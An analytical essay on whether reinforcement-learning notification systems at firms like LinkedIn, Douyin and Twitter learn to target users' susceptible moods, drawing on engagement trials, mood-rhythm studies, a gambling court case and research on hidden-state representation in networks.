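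Douyin's system goes further and chooses when to make its next decision. The version that Zhang and colleagues describe has two main parts. A planning model sets the delay until the system next considers the user, anywhere from minutes to a day. When that time comes, an execution model decides whether to send. (A small filter in front of it discards unpromising cases to save computing power, and events such as a favourite creator going live can also start the process.) Both models aim at the same return:

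Rₜ = Σ ( r⁺ − λ r⁻ )

The positive reward r⁺ is 1 when the user becomes active and 0 afterwards. The negative reward r⁻ records that the user has turned notifications off, and λ sets its weight. The engineers trained the models with many values of λ, so the company can change the balance without retraining.

Zhang and colleagues report a pattern that resembles the app's move to 11 p.m. Among heavy Douyin users who were inactive at the time, the execution model's approval rate for notifications rose over the day and peaked in the evening. Their explanation, which doesn't involve mood, is that a heavy user who hasn't opened the app by 10 a.m. will probably do so later without a message. By late evening few chances remain, so a notification is more likely to be the reason the person becomes active that day.

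The reward supports this reading because it counts only the first time a person becomes active. The evening fall in the approval rate for people who rarely used Douyin also supports it. If tiredness or loneliness were the whole explanation, we would expect some rise in both groups. Mood may still contribute, and the current time and recent activity are both inputs. But an evening peak in a company's sending schedule is weak evidence of exploitation when the company counts active users by the day.

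### Emotion as a proposed input

Mood is missing from these lists of inputs, but engineers have considered adding it. *Nurture* (Ho, Koseoglu and colleagues, 2018) describes a research prototype that chose when to send notifications based on the time of day, the type of day, the user's location, their movement and whether they had responded to a notification in the last hour. These five inputs gave 144 possible situations. The system's reward was positive if the user responded to a notification, negative if they dismissed it and zero if they ignored it.

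Ho and colleagues tested their prototype only on simulated users, which they built from recorded daily routines and 3,019 survey answers about how people would respond in described situations. Q-learning reached a response rate of 93.8%, compared with 77.4% for a conventional classifier. The survey answers cannot show how people respond when they are actually tired or upset.

Ho and colleagues suggested that later versions could infer emotion from a smart speaker's microphone and stress from a watch that measures the skin's electrical activity. They hoped to interrupt people less by using these signals, which are closely related to whether a person is available. The same inputs would give a system trained to maximise conversions a measure of the user's mood. Commercial engineers could add them for the same reason as Ho and colleagues, but the reward would determine how the system used them.

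### Choosing the words as well as the time

Some newer systems choose a message's wording as well as its timing. Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler (2026), in *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing*, report an 11-month trial of one such system. All three work for Aampe, which sells the system. The trial randomly assigned 90% of about 8.8 million inactive users of a delivery app to Aampe's system and the other 10% to the app's ordinary messaging. For each user, the system chose the hour, day, frequency and channel, and assembled the message from parts that marketers had written. Its listed inputs were demographics, past interactions and use of the app, and did not include mood.

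In the first four months, while marketers were supplying new material, the number of days on which people opened the app from a push notification rose by 65.3%. The number of days on which they bought something rose by only 0.3%, with a margin of error of 0.24 points. Over the next seven months, when the system ran without the marketers, purchase days rose by 0.2%, with a margin of 0.27 points, so the increase may have been zero. A system can therefore get people to tap on messages much more often without selling much more. This suggests that better timing does not always have a large effect on purchases. The effect could still have been larger for a small group of people, and both groups in the trial were receiving marketing messages.

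Language models can now write the whole message. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* surveys several such systems and reports that one at the video platform Kuaishou raised the click rate by 14.08%. At the delivery company DoorDash, engineers kept the recommended item and the timing the same and changed only the wording, which raised engagement by 1.8%. The DoorDash figure is therefore the better guide to the effect of wording alone. An online shop in the survey used a language model to choose among appeals to urgency, value, popularity and novelty based on the type of user and their past responses.

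When one system controls both wording and timing, it can learn from reward which wording works best at which time. Suppose the shopping app tries the phrase "you deserve a treat" at all hours, and the phrase sells best at 11 p.m. The app will start using it mostly at that hour, even if it works then only because many customers have had a bad day. The app would learn what to tell unhappy people without any data on who is unhappy. The survey warns that messages with false urgency or scarcity are manipulative and recommends explicit guardrails against them. These guardrails would not catch "you deserve a treat," because it makes no false claim.

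Some advanced notification systems choose what to send but not when. *HGenPush* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at Kuaishou that decides which video or creator to promote in a notification. It raised daily active users by 0.181%. Accounts of the system at the language-learning app Duolingo disagree about whether it chooses the time. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* lists timing among the things that Duolingo's contextual bandit improves, whereas O'Brien and colleagues write that the bandit chooses which notification to send and does not address when. Their description is more specific, so Duolingo's bandit is doubtful evidence about timing.

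### The case for long-term rewards

Engineers who build these systems reply to the charge of exploitation that a company has a reason to send as many notifications as it can only if it cares about nothing beyond the next click. People who feel pestered turn notifications off or stop visiting, and Prabhakar and colleagues argue that pursuing immediate engagement can harm long-term engagement. If the reward counts later visits and penalizes disabled notifications, the company's interest should move closer to the user's.

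The results of the online tests support part of this argument. The table compares each system with the one it replaced or competed with.

| System | Compared with | Visits or active users | Notifications sent | Signs of annoyance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn double Q-network (Yuan and colleagues) | Survival-model rule, one week | Visits +0.30% | −3.49% | Unfollowed notifications −4.37% |
| LinkedIn conservative Q-learning (Prabhakar and colleagues) | Rule using predicted visits and clicks | Visits +0.24% | −1.73% | Not reported |
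| LinkedIn decision transformer (Ocejo and colleagues) | Conservative Q-learning, one week | Visits +0.72% | −1.68% | Not reported |
| Twitter streak model, κ = 0.2 (O'Brien and colleagues) | Fixed threshold for each user type, 33 days | Daily active users +0.20% | −5.79% | No significant change in users with notifications on |
| Douyin self-timed system (Zhang and colleagues) | Times planned in advance, 14 days | Active days +0.28% | Not reported | Users turning notifications off −1.91% |

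Each system increased user activity, and the four with figures on message volume did so while sending fewer messages. Douyin's planning model also spread messages out, reducing the share that arrived within 20 minutes of the previous one by about 36%. Someone who dislikes constant interruptions is probably better off under these systems than under the ones they replaced.

The Twitter experiment also included a group without such restraint, in which the system sent every notification it could until the person reached a daily limit. This comes close to polling. The system sent 16.78% more notifications than the threshold rule, and the share that people opened fell by about 12%. But the number of daily active users rose by 0.41%, twice the gain from the best streak model, and the number of people who kept notifications on did not change significantly. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people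 rarely change this setting, which makes an effect hard to detect. The harm may also take longer than the experiment's 33 days to appear. During those days, however, users did little that would have trained a system to stop polling.

### What long-term rewards leave unpunished

A reward can include only what the company records. Annoyance often leaves a record, because an irritated person can dismiss a message or turn notifications off. But regret about a purchase may go unrecorded. Someone who orders a jacket when she feels low and blames herself afterwards, like the people Money and Mental Health described, has little reason to turn off the notification that prompted the purchase.

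In the shopping app example, 36 of the 46 purchases that 1,000 evening messages add happen only because the customers are susceptible. Suppose half of these 36 customers regret the purchase, and one in twenty of those, or about 0.9 customers, turns notifications off. If each of them would otherwise have made ten more purchases in response to later messages, the app loses 9 future purchases and still gains 37 overall. A long-term reward would stop the evening messages only if at least about a quarter of the customers with regrets turned notifications off. These figures are invented, but they show that how well a long-term reward protects customers depends on how they react to regret as well as on how many of them feel it.

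If many people did leave after a bad purchase, a long-term reward would discourage such sales, and this may happen when the purchases are expensive or frequent. The system would also need to connect the departure with the message. Yuan and colleagues trained and tested their network on one-week periods, which they name as a limitation. If a customer sees what she spent on her bank statement a month later and then deletes the app, one week of data would not include her departure. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. Twitter might care whether a person is still using the platform a year from now, but rewards that far ahead are difficult to measure and optimise.

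Planning further ahead can even increase the reward from exploitation. Suppose a social app's reward is one point per daily visit, with a discount factor of 0.9. A single visit is worth 1, but a visit every day from now on is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If a person gets into the habit of opening the app when she feels lonely in the evening, and notifications help sustain that habit, their long-term value is high. The company would see a loyal user, and the reward is the same whether she is glad of the companionship or wishes she spent her evenings differently.

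The penalty on volume is the same for every message, whatever the recipient's state, so it favors the messages that work best. If the shopping app is polling its customers, a penalty of 3 percentage points of uplift per message makes it drop the morning message and keep the one at 11 p.m. Customers then get half as many messages, but added purchases at susceptible moments fall only from 50 to 40 a day per 1,000 customers, and their share of all added purchases rises from 77% to 87%.

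O'Brien and colleagues concede that discounted opens are not their true objective, since people can open notifications without getting value from them. A company could bring the reward closer to that objective by adding a term for regret, for example to the weighted reward that Prabhakar and colleagues used. A shop could estimate regret from returned goods or by asking customers a week after the purchase. No such term is reported for any of the production systems described here.

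## Whether the moments that convert best are moments of weakness

A timing system can concentrate on susceptible moments only if mood varies with something the system observes, such as the hour or a customer's recent behaviour, and if some moods make people more likely to do things they later regret. Researchers have found daily and weekly rhythms in mood, although the differences look small. Studies of gambling provide detailed evidence about behaviour people regret, but much of that evidence could be explained in other ways.

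### Mood over the day and the week

Golder and Macy (2011), in *Diurnal and Seasonal Mood Vary with Work, Sleep, and Daylength*, looked for mood rhythms in 509 million public Twitter messages by about 2.4 million people. They counted positive and negative English emotion words from standard lists, then compared each person's messages with that person's own average. This removes lasting differences between cheerful and gloomy people and leaves the changes within each person.

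Positive emotion peaked early in the morning and again near midnight. Negative emotion was lowest in the morning and rose through the day to a peak at night. The two were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.08), so people's messages could become more positive and more negative at the same hour.

This only partly supports the idea that the shopping app's customers feel low at 11 p.m. Negative emotion is high at that hour, but so is positive emotion. The study also covers only moments when people chose to post. Someone tweeting at midnight may be enjoying a night out, while a tired and lonely customer may be scrolling without writing anything. Earlier studies give no firmer answer. Golder and Macy note that these relied heavily on small samples of American students and disagreed about when negative emotion peaks, and that several found no daily pattern in it.

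The weekly pattern was clearer but small. Positive emotion scored 0.058 on average at weekends and 0.054 on weekdays, a difference of about 7%. In the United Arab Emirates, where the traditional working week ran from Sunday to Thursday, positive emotion was higher on Fridays and Saturdays (0.057) than on other days (0.055). The pattern therefore seems to follow people's work schedules. A system that learns from responses in each country could pick up the local pattern without data on those schedules.

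With so many messages, even a negligible effect can be statistically significant. For example, positive emotion was higher at times of year when the days were getting longer, but the correlation was only about 0.001, so changes in day length accounted for almost none of the variation in mood.

A large company could still detect a small daily pattern. Emotional words don't directly measure readiness to buy, but suppose the share of susceptible customers also varied by 7%, from 25% at 10 a.m. to 26.75% at 11 p.m. With the purchase rates from the earlier example, 5.25% of customers would buy after a morning message and 5.41% after an evening one. The company would need to send about 320,000 messages at each time to tell these rates apart, which an app with 100,000 customers could do in about a week.

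Reward would then favor the evening, but the change would hardly affect the app's customers. The share of added purchases made at susceptible moments would rise only from 77% to 79%. That share rose from 53% to 87% in the original example, where the proportion of customers who were susceptible was four times as high in the evening. How far a system concentrates on susceptible moments therefore depends on how much mood varies with what the system observes, and the weekly rhythm of mood on Twitter is much weaker than the rhythm in that example.

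Averages over millions of people may understate the rhythms of individuals. Golder and Macy found that "night owls", the people most active late at night, had markedly different patterns of positive and negative emotion. A system that learns a personal schedule, as Uber's does, could respond to that difference, but one that uses only the hour could not.

The relevant mood may also depend on the product. In the PHD survey, American women felt worst about their appearance in the mornings, when Golder and Macy found the least negative emotion. Both can be true, since someone can wake up cheerful and still dislike how she looks. A system selling make-up and one selling takeaway meals could therefore learn to target different hours, even if mood affected both kinds of purchase.

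People's tastes change with the hour too. *Global music streaming data reveal diurnal and seasonal patterns of affective preference* covers 765 million plays by 1 million people in 51 countries. Listeners chose more relaxing music late at night and more energetic music during business hours, including the middle of the afternoon, when people express the least emotion. Someone might play a quiet song because they already feel calm or because they want to calm down, so the hour predicts what people want to hear better than it predicts how they feel. A music service that suggested quiet songs at 11 p.m. might just be giving its listeners what they like.

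### Who is awake at 2 a.m.

The hour also affects which people a message reaches. Research publicised by the charity GambleAware (2017) found that problem gamblers were more likely than other gamblers to place bets between midnight and 4 a.m. They also gambled throughout the week, while the others gambled mostly on Saturdays. Problem gamblers staked an average of £98 on days when they bet, compared with £14 for the others.

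These findings do not show that anyone's judgement is worse at 2 a.m., because a larger share of the people betting at that hour may have a gambling problem, even if each person is equally easy to persuade at any time of day. Golder and Macy criticised earlier Twitter studies for similarly confusing changes within individuals with differences between people who are active at different hours.

Suppose a system chooses when to send a betting company's messages. Problem gamblers make up 2% of the customers who respond at noon and 10% of those who respond at 2 a.m., and everyone who responds stakes their usual daily amount. The average stake is then £15.68 at noon and £22.40 at 2 a.m., and problem gamblers' share of the money rises from 12.5% to about 44%. If the system's reward is the amount staked, a response at 2 a.m. is worth 43% more than one at noon. If the reward is 1 for any bet, whatever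 its size, the two responses are worth the same. The shares of problem gamblers are invented, but they show that the choice of reward can determine whether a system targets people with a gambling problem.

Strictly speaking, such a system exploits a lasting condition rather than a susceptible moment, which involves a passing emotional state. The two may occur together, because someone with a gambling problem may find it harder to stop on some nights than on others. To tell them apart, researchers would have to follow the same gamblers over time and record how they felt, rather than compare problem gamblers with other gamblers.

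### A betting company's models in court

A court case in England has made public how Sky Betting and Gaming (SBG) used its customers' behaviour in marketing. The claimant, whom the courts call RTM, was a problem gambler and SBG customer. He argued that between 2017 and early 2019 SBG had used his data unlawfully and that its marketing had made him gamble and lose more. The Guardian's *UK betting giants under fire for ads targeting at-risk gamblers* (2025) put his losses at £46,000.

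SBG kept about 500 data points on each customer and updated them continuously, according to Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling*. RTM's lawyer said these included a customer's favourite time of day for gambling. The company also built "propensity models", which predict what a customer is likely to do. One estimated how likely customers who bet on sports outside matches were to bet during them too, and the marketing team used it to find people who would be receptive to encouragement. Another predicted whether bingo players would try side games. The company flagged customers with "abnormally high activity" on a product to improve its offers to them.

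None of these models predicts mood, but unusually high activity is also one of the signs of problem gambling that GambleAware describes. In its research, problem gamblers typically bet 5 to 90 times a day, and other gamblers 2 to 7 times. A company that looks for its most active customers to sell them more will therefore find many people with a gambling problem, whether or not it means to. According to Computer Weekly's *High Court*, SBG's own witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive "high-value" customers might also be among those most at risk.

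SBG had a separate system that was supposed to identify customers at risk and stop marketing to them, but it never stopped the marketing to RTM. The judge found that the company had set the financial triggers too high for a man of his modest means to realistically reach, even when he was spending all the money he could get. Meanwhile, the marketing models classed him as high-value. An auditor who relied on SBG's own measure of risk would have concluded that the company was not marketing to a vulnerable person.

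The Guardian reported that SBG sent RTM at least 1,389 marketing emails in 2017 and 2018, nearly two a day, and that he often deposited money as a direct result. At that rate the company did not need to know when he would find it hardest to resist, because a recent offer would usually be in his inbox. The figures do not show how much he would have deposited without the emails, because someone who gambles almost every day will often deposit soon after an email even if it has no effect.

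In January 2025 the High Court ruled for RTM. Mrs Justice Collins Rice accepted that he had taken deliberate steps that indicated consent to the marketing, but held that his gambling problem had impaired his ability to choose freely, so the consent was not legally effective. She left compensation for a later hearing.

SBG won its appeal in the Court of Appeal in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026). The judges held that the test for consent is objective. A company must show that the customer signified agreement by an action, such as ticking a box, and that this agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It does not have to prove what was in the customer's mind, and the customer's individual vulnerability is irrelevant to whether they consented. The judges also found no evidence that SBG had used cookies to personalise the direct marketing RTM complained about. SBG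 had built its customer profiles mainly from customers' transactions.

That last finding matters for systems without a mood variable. A company can build marketing profiles from bets and deposits alone, without data about anyone's health or feelings. SBG accepted that a gambling company could not rely on its own "legitimate interests" to justify marketing to a problem gambler if it had "grounds to know" of the problem. But the High Court had not found that SBG had such grounds. If liability depended on what a company actually knew, a company that never labelled its customers' vulnerabilities would be in a stronger position than one that did.

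The Court of Appeal left open a possible answer to this difficulty, suggesting that using someone's data might be unfair if the company knew *or should have known* that something was compromising the person's ability to choose. That could apply to a company whose only evidence was a record of heavy losses. RTM's claim that SBG processed his data unfairly remains undecided, and the court held that the case must go back to the High Court.

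The law may change again. The UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) records that RTM received permission to appeal in part on 28 September 2026. The listed issues include whether consent is purely objective or has subjective elements. The courts have so far ruled on consent, not on whether particular emails reached RTM at susceptible moments.

### Free moments and existing interests

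People's availability could explain much of what looks like exploitation of their moods. People who are asleep, driving or in a meeting cannot respond to a message, however they feel. Health researchers use the term "receptivity" for a person's ability and willingness to take in a message at a given moment. In the workplace trial by Bidargaddi and colleagues, messages had their largest effect at midday on weekends, when the office workers who used the app were probably off work.

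A small difference in how many customers are looking at their phones can outweigh a mood rhythm as weak as the one in the Twitter data. In the example with 25% of customers susceptible in the morning and 26.75% in the evening, a message adds 3.25 percentage points to the purchase rate at 10 a.m. and 3.41 at 11 p.m. If 5% fewer customers looked at their phones at 11 p.m. than at 10 a.m., the later hour would lose its advantage. The real difference is probably far larger than 5%. A system that uses only the time of day is therefore likely to follow people's routines more closely than their moods, unless mood varies much more over the day than the weekly pattern suggests.

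A person can have a phone in hand without being available for a message. *Not So Timely* (2025) used data from a large Chinese push notification platform to test the common assumption that the best time to send a message is when someone turns on their screen. One part of the study compared cases just on either side of the boundaries of the platform's "listening windows", assuming that cases this close to a boundary differ only in the treatment. Messages sent at screen-on moments reduced people's use of the app that day.

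The other part of the study used cases where a person's screen came on moments before an app asked the platform to send a message, because the delay between the two was almost random. Messages that arrived one to two minutes after the screen came on produced significantly more engagement than those that arrived immediately. The study's explanation is that immediate messages can feel intrusive.

This result supports the view that people respond best when a message does not get in their way. Someone who picks up the phone to answer a call or check a train time has something to do, and may be free a minute or two later. But mood could also explain the result, since after two minutes the person might be scrolling out of boredom, which could make them easier to persuade. The study measured app use, so it also cannot show whether people were glad of the extra time they spent on the app.

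The finding also shows how a system could learn to send messages at the wrong time if it measured only immediate responses. Suppose some people open an app when a message appears as the screen comes on, but others are annoyed and stay away for the rest of the day. A reward for opens within a minute would count the people who opened the app but miss those who stayed away. That moment would then convert best because of how the company had defined success, not because people were free or susceptible.

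People also respond to messages about things that already interest them. GambleAware's finding that most gamblers bet mainly on Saturdays may reflect the sports calendar more than their moods. A system that sent betting offers on Saturday afternoons could be reaching football fans who had planned to bet anyway. SBG's model of betting during matches could likewise pick out people who enjoy it and can afford it. A customer may gamble most at a particular hour because his favourite sport is on then, or because he can't sleep.

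Wanting a message when it arrives does not show that a person is free of weakness at that moment. The Court of Appeal noted that Collins Rice had accepted that RTM wanted SBG's marketing and perhaps even craved it. RTM, by his own account, had lost ten years of his life to gambling. A study that measured only whether people welcomed an offer when it arrived would have counted SBG's emails to him as a success. Later regret also does not prove that a passing mood caused a decision, because people regret bets they placed calmly and lost.

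The two explanations can both be true of the same system. As with polling, even if the shopping app based its schedule entirely on free time, most of its added sales would be to susceptible customers. The share would be 77% if a quarter of customers were susceptible at every hour. Evidence that a company's timing follows lunch breaks and bedtimes would show that mood did not determine the schedule, but the company's sales could still depend on mood.

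### A bonus after a run of bad luck

One system at SBG does act at a moment that seems likely to be emotional. DataIQ's *Data-Driven Brand Marketer* describes how the company's online casino, Sky Vegas, looked for players on an unusually unlucky run. Within two seconds of a game's result, it could credit such a player with a bonus and send a message. In a two-month comparison with a control group, the bonus considerably reduced the number of players who had stopped playing one, seven and 14 days later.

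The casino did not measure mood, but a run of losses is a plausible proxy for frustration or disappointment. A player might otherwise decide to stop at that point, and one who later regretted carrying on might wish the bonus had not arrived. But the system appears to have followed a rule that staff designed, not one it learned from reward. The company also excluded customers it considered at risk of problem gambling, although RTM's case shows that SBG's checks could miss people in serious trouble.

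The test does not show whether timing made a difference, because a free bonus might encourage people to come back whenever they receive it. To find out whether the losing streak mattered, the company would have needed to give the same bonus to similar players at other times and compare how many stayed. It would also have needed to ask players whether they were glad they had continued, since fewer players leaving could mean that they had more fun or that they lost more money.

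None of this evidence shows that a deployed system has learned to concentrate its messages on susceptible moments. Golder and Macy measured expressions of mood but not responses to marketing. *Not So Timely* measured how people responded to timing, without measuring their mood or regret. RTM's case documents harmful gambling and heavy marketing, but it does not match individual emails to his state when they arrived. Showing this directly would require all of these measurements for the same people, and a comparison with what they did when no message came.

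The claim that a timing system exploits moods it does not represent therefore remains an inference. It is weakest for a shop that knows only the time of day, because the measured rhythms are small and people's routines probably matter more. It is more plausible for a betting company with detailed records of each customer's behaviour, because heavy play can be both a sign of a gambling problem and a source of revenue.

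## When a network trained on reward forms a variable for mood

A betting company's system could track its customers' emotional states from their betting records, even if no engineer had labelled those states. Whether the system would then represent mood depends on what "represent" means, and someone who says it does not may mean any of four things.

### Four claims about what a system lacks

1. The system has no mood input. It receives no questionnaire answers, diary entries or emotion estimates.
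2. Nobody could decode mood from its activations, because a probe trained on them would do no better than guessing.
3. A probe could decode mood, but the system does not use that information when it acts.
4. The system uses information about mood, but only merged with other causes of conversion.

The shopping app has no mood input, which anyone can check by reading its list of input columns. But a network can still form a mood variable from other inputs. Each of the other three claims would rule out such a variable if true, but the published accounts of the systems at Uber, LinkedIn, Twitter and Douyin support only the claim that there is no mood input.

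The claim that nobody could decode mood is much stronger, and it cannot be strictly true of a policy that depends on people's state. If the app sends more messages when customers are low, then the decision to send is evidence that a customer is low. The network computes that decision from its last layer of activations, so this layer must carry at least as much information about mood as the decision does, though perhaps too little for a probe to detect. The argument fails only for policies that ignore people's state, such as polling.

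A network can also contain information that doesn't affect a particular decision. Suppose the app's network uses scrolling speed only to set the size of the product pictures. If restless people scroll faster, a probe could read restlessness from the activations, even though changing the pattern it reads would not change when the app sends a message.

In the merged case, the network might compute a single number that rises when customers feel low, when they have just been paid and when it rains, and send a message whenever that number is high. Mood affects the decision, but no part of the network represents mood separately from pay or the weather. We would expect this case when a network learns from reward alone, and it is also the hardest to classify.

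### Behaviour without a stored rule

In the 1970s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett described a programmer who said that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The description was accurate and useful, since an opponent could plan around the habit. But no line of the program contained such a rule, and the habit came from other rules working together.

An observer might say in the same way that the shopping app goes after lonely people. That description could predict the app's next message well even if the app stores only purchase rates for different hours. But unlike the chess program, which has the queen's position as an input, the app has no input for loneliness. It reaches lonely people only as long as loneliness correlates with the hour. If lonely customers started going to bed at nine, the app would keep writing at 11 p.m. until enough sales data had changed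 its estimates. A system that could recognise loneliness from people's behaviour could start messaging them earlier at once.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a more general case in "Intelligence without representation" (1991). *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) summarises his view as being that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of perception and action without explicit representations. The app fits this description well, because it can read the clock and count sales without needing a model of evenings.

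Richens and colleagues grant that the success of model-free systems has largely supported Brooks's view, but they also cite growing evidence that such systems may learn implicit models of their environment. The label "model-free" describes what an algorithm is designed to estimate, which may differ from what the network ends up containing. In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Abel (2020) calls the boundaries between families of algorithms relatively loose, because many algorithms do something like building the functions they officially leave out.

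### Whether the score itself represents mood

A critic could reply that the app has had a mood variable all along, namely the score on which it bases its decisions. In the example with two sending times, the uplift was 0.01 + 0.09p, where p is the probability that a customer is susceptible. Nothing else in the formula varies, so anyone who has the score can recover p:

p = (uplift − 0.01) / 0.09

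An uplift of 4.6 percentage points, for example, gives a p of 40%. The score rises and falls exactly with the share of susceptible customers, and the app acts on the score. On this view, the app measures susceptibility on an unusual scale, even though its engineers named the score "uplift".

The critic is right about the example, but the example assumes that only mood changes how well a message works. Suppose that at 10 a.m. on payday a message raises ordinary customers' purchase rate by 4 points instead of 1, because they have money to spend. As on any other morning, 10% of customers are susceptible, and a message still raises their rate by 10 points. The uplift is then:

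0.10 × 10 + 0.90 × 4 = 4.6 points

The score is the same as at 11 p.m. The critic's formula would put the share of susceptible customers at 40%, when it is 10%. Of the 46 purchases that 1,000 payday messages add, 10 come from susceptible customers, or 22%, compared with 87% in the evening. The app treats the two moments the same way because its score measures extra sales, and mood is only one cause of extra sales.

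The strength of this reply depends on how often such cases arise. If payday comes once a month and the evening messages go out every night, an average of 39% of customers are susceptible when the score is 4.6, and the score would remain a good guide to mood in practice. If half of the moments with that score were like payday, the average would be 25%. Such moments may be common, because free time, discounts and football matches can have the same effect as payday.

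The score also changes with sales rather than feelings, so it carries information about mood without representing it. If low moods stopped affecting what people bought, the evening score would fall even though customers felt just as bad.

### Merging situations of equal value

Researchers who study reinforcement learning call this kind of merging state abstraction. Jong and Stone (2005) describe it in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* as mapping two distinct states to one abstract state if an agent should treat them in exactly the same way. Engineers often want this. Walsh, Li and Littman note in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* that decision makers that ignore irrelevant differences usually find solutions faster.

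*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes a hierarchy of state abstractions that runs from bisimulation, which merges least, to grouping states by their best action, which merges most. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines two states as bisimilar if every action brings the same immediate reward in both and the same chances of moving to each group of states. An intermediate form, which *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* (2022) calls a "Q*-irrelevance abstraction", merges states in which each action has the same long-run value under the best policy.

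The table applies these forms to the shopping app, which sends a message if the uplift exceeds 3 points.

| Form of merging | What the merged states share | Payday morning and 11 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation | Immediate reward and what follows, for every action | Merged only if customers behave the same way afterwards |
| Equal Q-values | Long-run value of every action | Merged if the long-run totals match |
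| Same best action | The best action | Merged, along with every other moment when sending is best |

The app's basic problem involves one message and one immediate reward, so later events don't count and all three forms merge the two moments. A long-term reward can separate them. Suppose customers who regret a purchase are more likely to delete the app. More of the evening's purchases come from susceptible customers, so the evening message loses the company more customers than the payday message does. The two moments then have different values, and a network must distinguish the moments to estimate those values accurately. The long-term rewards that engineers recommend to protect users may therefore lead a network to encode something close to mood.

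Even with long-term rewards, two moments can share a representation when different things follow from them. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) gives an example where four raw states collapse into two because their values match, even though the usual condition on what happens next fails. States that are only approximately alike can also be merged, and *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) sets bounds on how much an agent can lose by merging them. An evening with an uplift of 4.6 points and a payday with 4.5 could share one representation with almost no loss of sales.

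A neural network can merge different situations gradually, from layer to layer. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* treats a network's internal features as a state abstraction and the layers after them as the part that estimates value. The app's network receives the payday morning and the ordinary evening as different dates and hours but gives them the same score. A probe could tell them apart in the first layer but perhaps not in the last, so whether the network merges mood with other causes depends on which layer is examined.

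A network that merges too much can also fail to learn the best policy. Jong and Stone, following an earlier observation by McCallum, warn that the distinctions an agent needs to represent the best policy may not be enough to learn it. Suppose sending a message carries no direct penalty, and a morning message adds 1.9 points but annoys customers, which reduces the gain from an evening message from 4.6 points to 2. Sending the evening message is best either way, but the day's total is 3.9 points with the morning message and 4.6 without it.

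If the app doesn't distinguish annoyed customers from calm ones in the evening, it assigns the evening the same average value whatever it did that morning. It then treats the morning message as a gain of 1.9 points with no later loss, and keeps sending it. To correct this mistake, the app must track annoyance or something correlated with it, even though annoyance never changes the best evening action. A count of the messages already sent that day would be enough. LinkedIn's networks receive a count of recent notifications, so they could learn to avoid the mistake without a variable for how anyone feels.

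### What recurrent networks keep in memory

A recurrent network carries a set of numbers forward from each step to the next, which lets it use past observations. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, used Q-learning to train five kinds of recurrent network on problems whose state the agent can't fully observe. In one problem, the agent sees at the start of a corridor whether the treasure at the far end lies up or down, and has to remember this for the 50 or 100 steps of the corridor. In another, it climbs a mountain guided only by a noisy reading of its altitude.

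For each problem, Lambrechts and colleagues calculated the "belief", the probability of each possible state given everything the agent had observed. They estimated how much information the network's memory contained about this belief. This information and the reward increased together during training, with a correlation of 0.82 in the 50-step corridor and between 0.53 and 0.60 in the other problems. In the 50-step corridor, where knowing the state exactly takes about 6.7 bits, no network with less than 5 bits of information reached the highest reward. The networks learned this from reward, without any instruction to estimate the hidden state.

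Lambrechts and colleagues also added hidden variables that drifted at random and had no effect on reward. The network's memory held less and less information about these variables as training went on, even long after the network had found the best policy. But when the team added four of them to the corridor problem, the memory still held more information about the irrelevant variables than about the relevant ones, because there was more to know about them. A network can therefore hold a lot of information about something that does not help it earn reward.

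These results support the critic who expects a network to track mood. If mood affects purchases, and a customer's history reveals mood, a recurrent network trained on purchases will probably carry some information about it. But Lambrechts and colleagues measured information about the belief, not about the true state. In the shopping app, the belief is just p, which is 40% at 11 p.m. and 10% at 10 a.m., so a network that stores the hour carries this belief exactly. Yet the hour removes only about 0.09 of the 0.81 bits of uncertainty over whether a given customer is susceptible, so the network would have the right odds for each hour but very little information about how any one customer feels.

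The corridor is also a harsher test than the app's problem, because an agent that forgets the first observation has to guess where the treasure is. A shop can make money by acting on averages, so it has less need to judge each customer correctly.

### When networks fail to learn the hidden state

Allchin (2026), in the preprint *When Does Reward Teach State?*, looked for networks that earn reward without learning the hidden state. The experiments use automata, simple machines that move between a few states as they read symbols. At each step the agent has a 50% chance of choosing the next symbol, and otherwise the symbol is random. The agent earns a reward of 1 if the machine finishes in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. In one task, the machine must have read an even number of 1s by the end. The agent sees every symbol but never the state, though it could always work out the state from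 the symbols.

Allchin trained networks on 153 randomly generated automata, after confirming that the same kind of network could learn the states under direct supervision. Of these, 103 were permutation automata, in which no symbol leads from two different states to the same one. Differences between states therefore never disappear, so the agent has to keep something like a running count from the first symbol. A probe failed to recover the state to the required standard for 86 of the 103 permutation automata and 20 of the 50 others.

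In Allchin's results, the median reward among the 106 automata where the probe failed was 48% of the best achievable. Training reached 85% on 28 automata, and the probe recovered the state in all but 2 of them. A network can therefore earn high reward without representing the state, but this is rare, at least in tasks like these. Allchin also checked whether the networks had merely merged states that did not need separating. Treating states with the same best actions and the same value as one did not change which automata failed.

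These figures also support the critic, since the networks that did well nearly always encoded the hidden state. But Allchin kept only tasks in which random play did clearly worse than the best possible play. A company does not choose its sales problem this way, and the shopping app can follow mood profitably with a table of two hours.

Mood also differs from the automata that were hardest for networks to learn. Mood fades, so a customer's last few days probably reveal more about it than a count going back months. That makes it closer to the tasks in which recent symbols are enough, which Allchin's networks learned more often. The automata were of this easier kind in all seven sets of real business records that Allchin examined, which covered processes such as loan applications and billing.

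Occasional clues to the hidden state also help a network represent it. In one counting task, a probe of a network trained on reward alone was only 14 percentage points more accurate than guessing the most common state. When an extra symbol revealed the true state on 10% of steps, the advantage rose to 38 points, and to 47 when the network also had to predict that symbol. An app's network might likewise form a mood variable more easily if customers sometimes reveal their mood, perhaps in a complaint or a product review, than if its only input is a clock.

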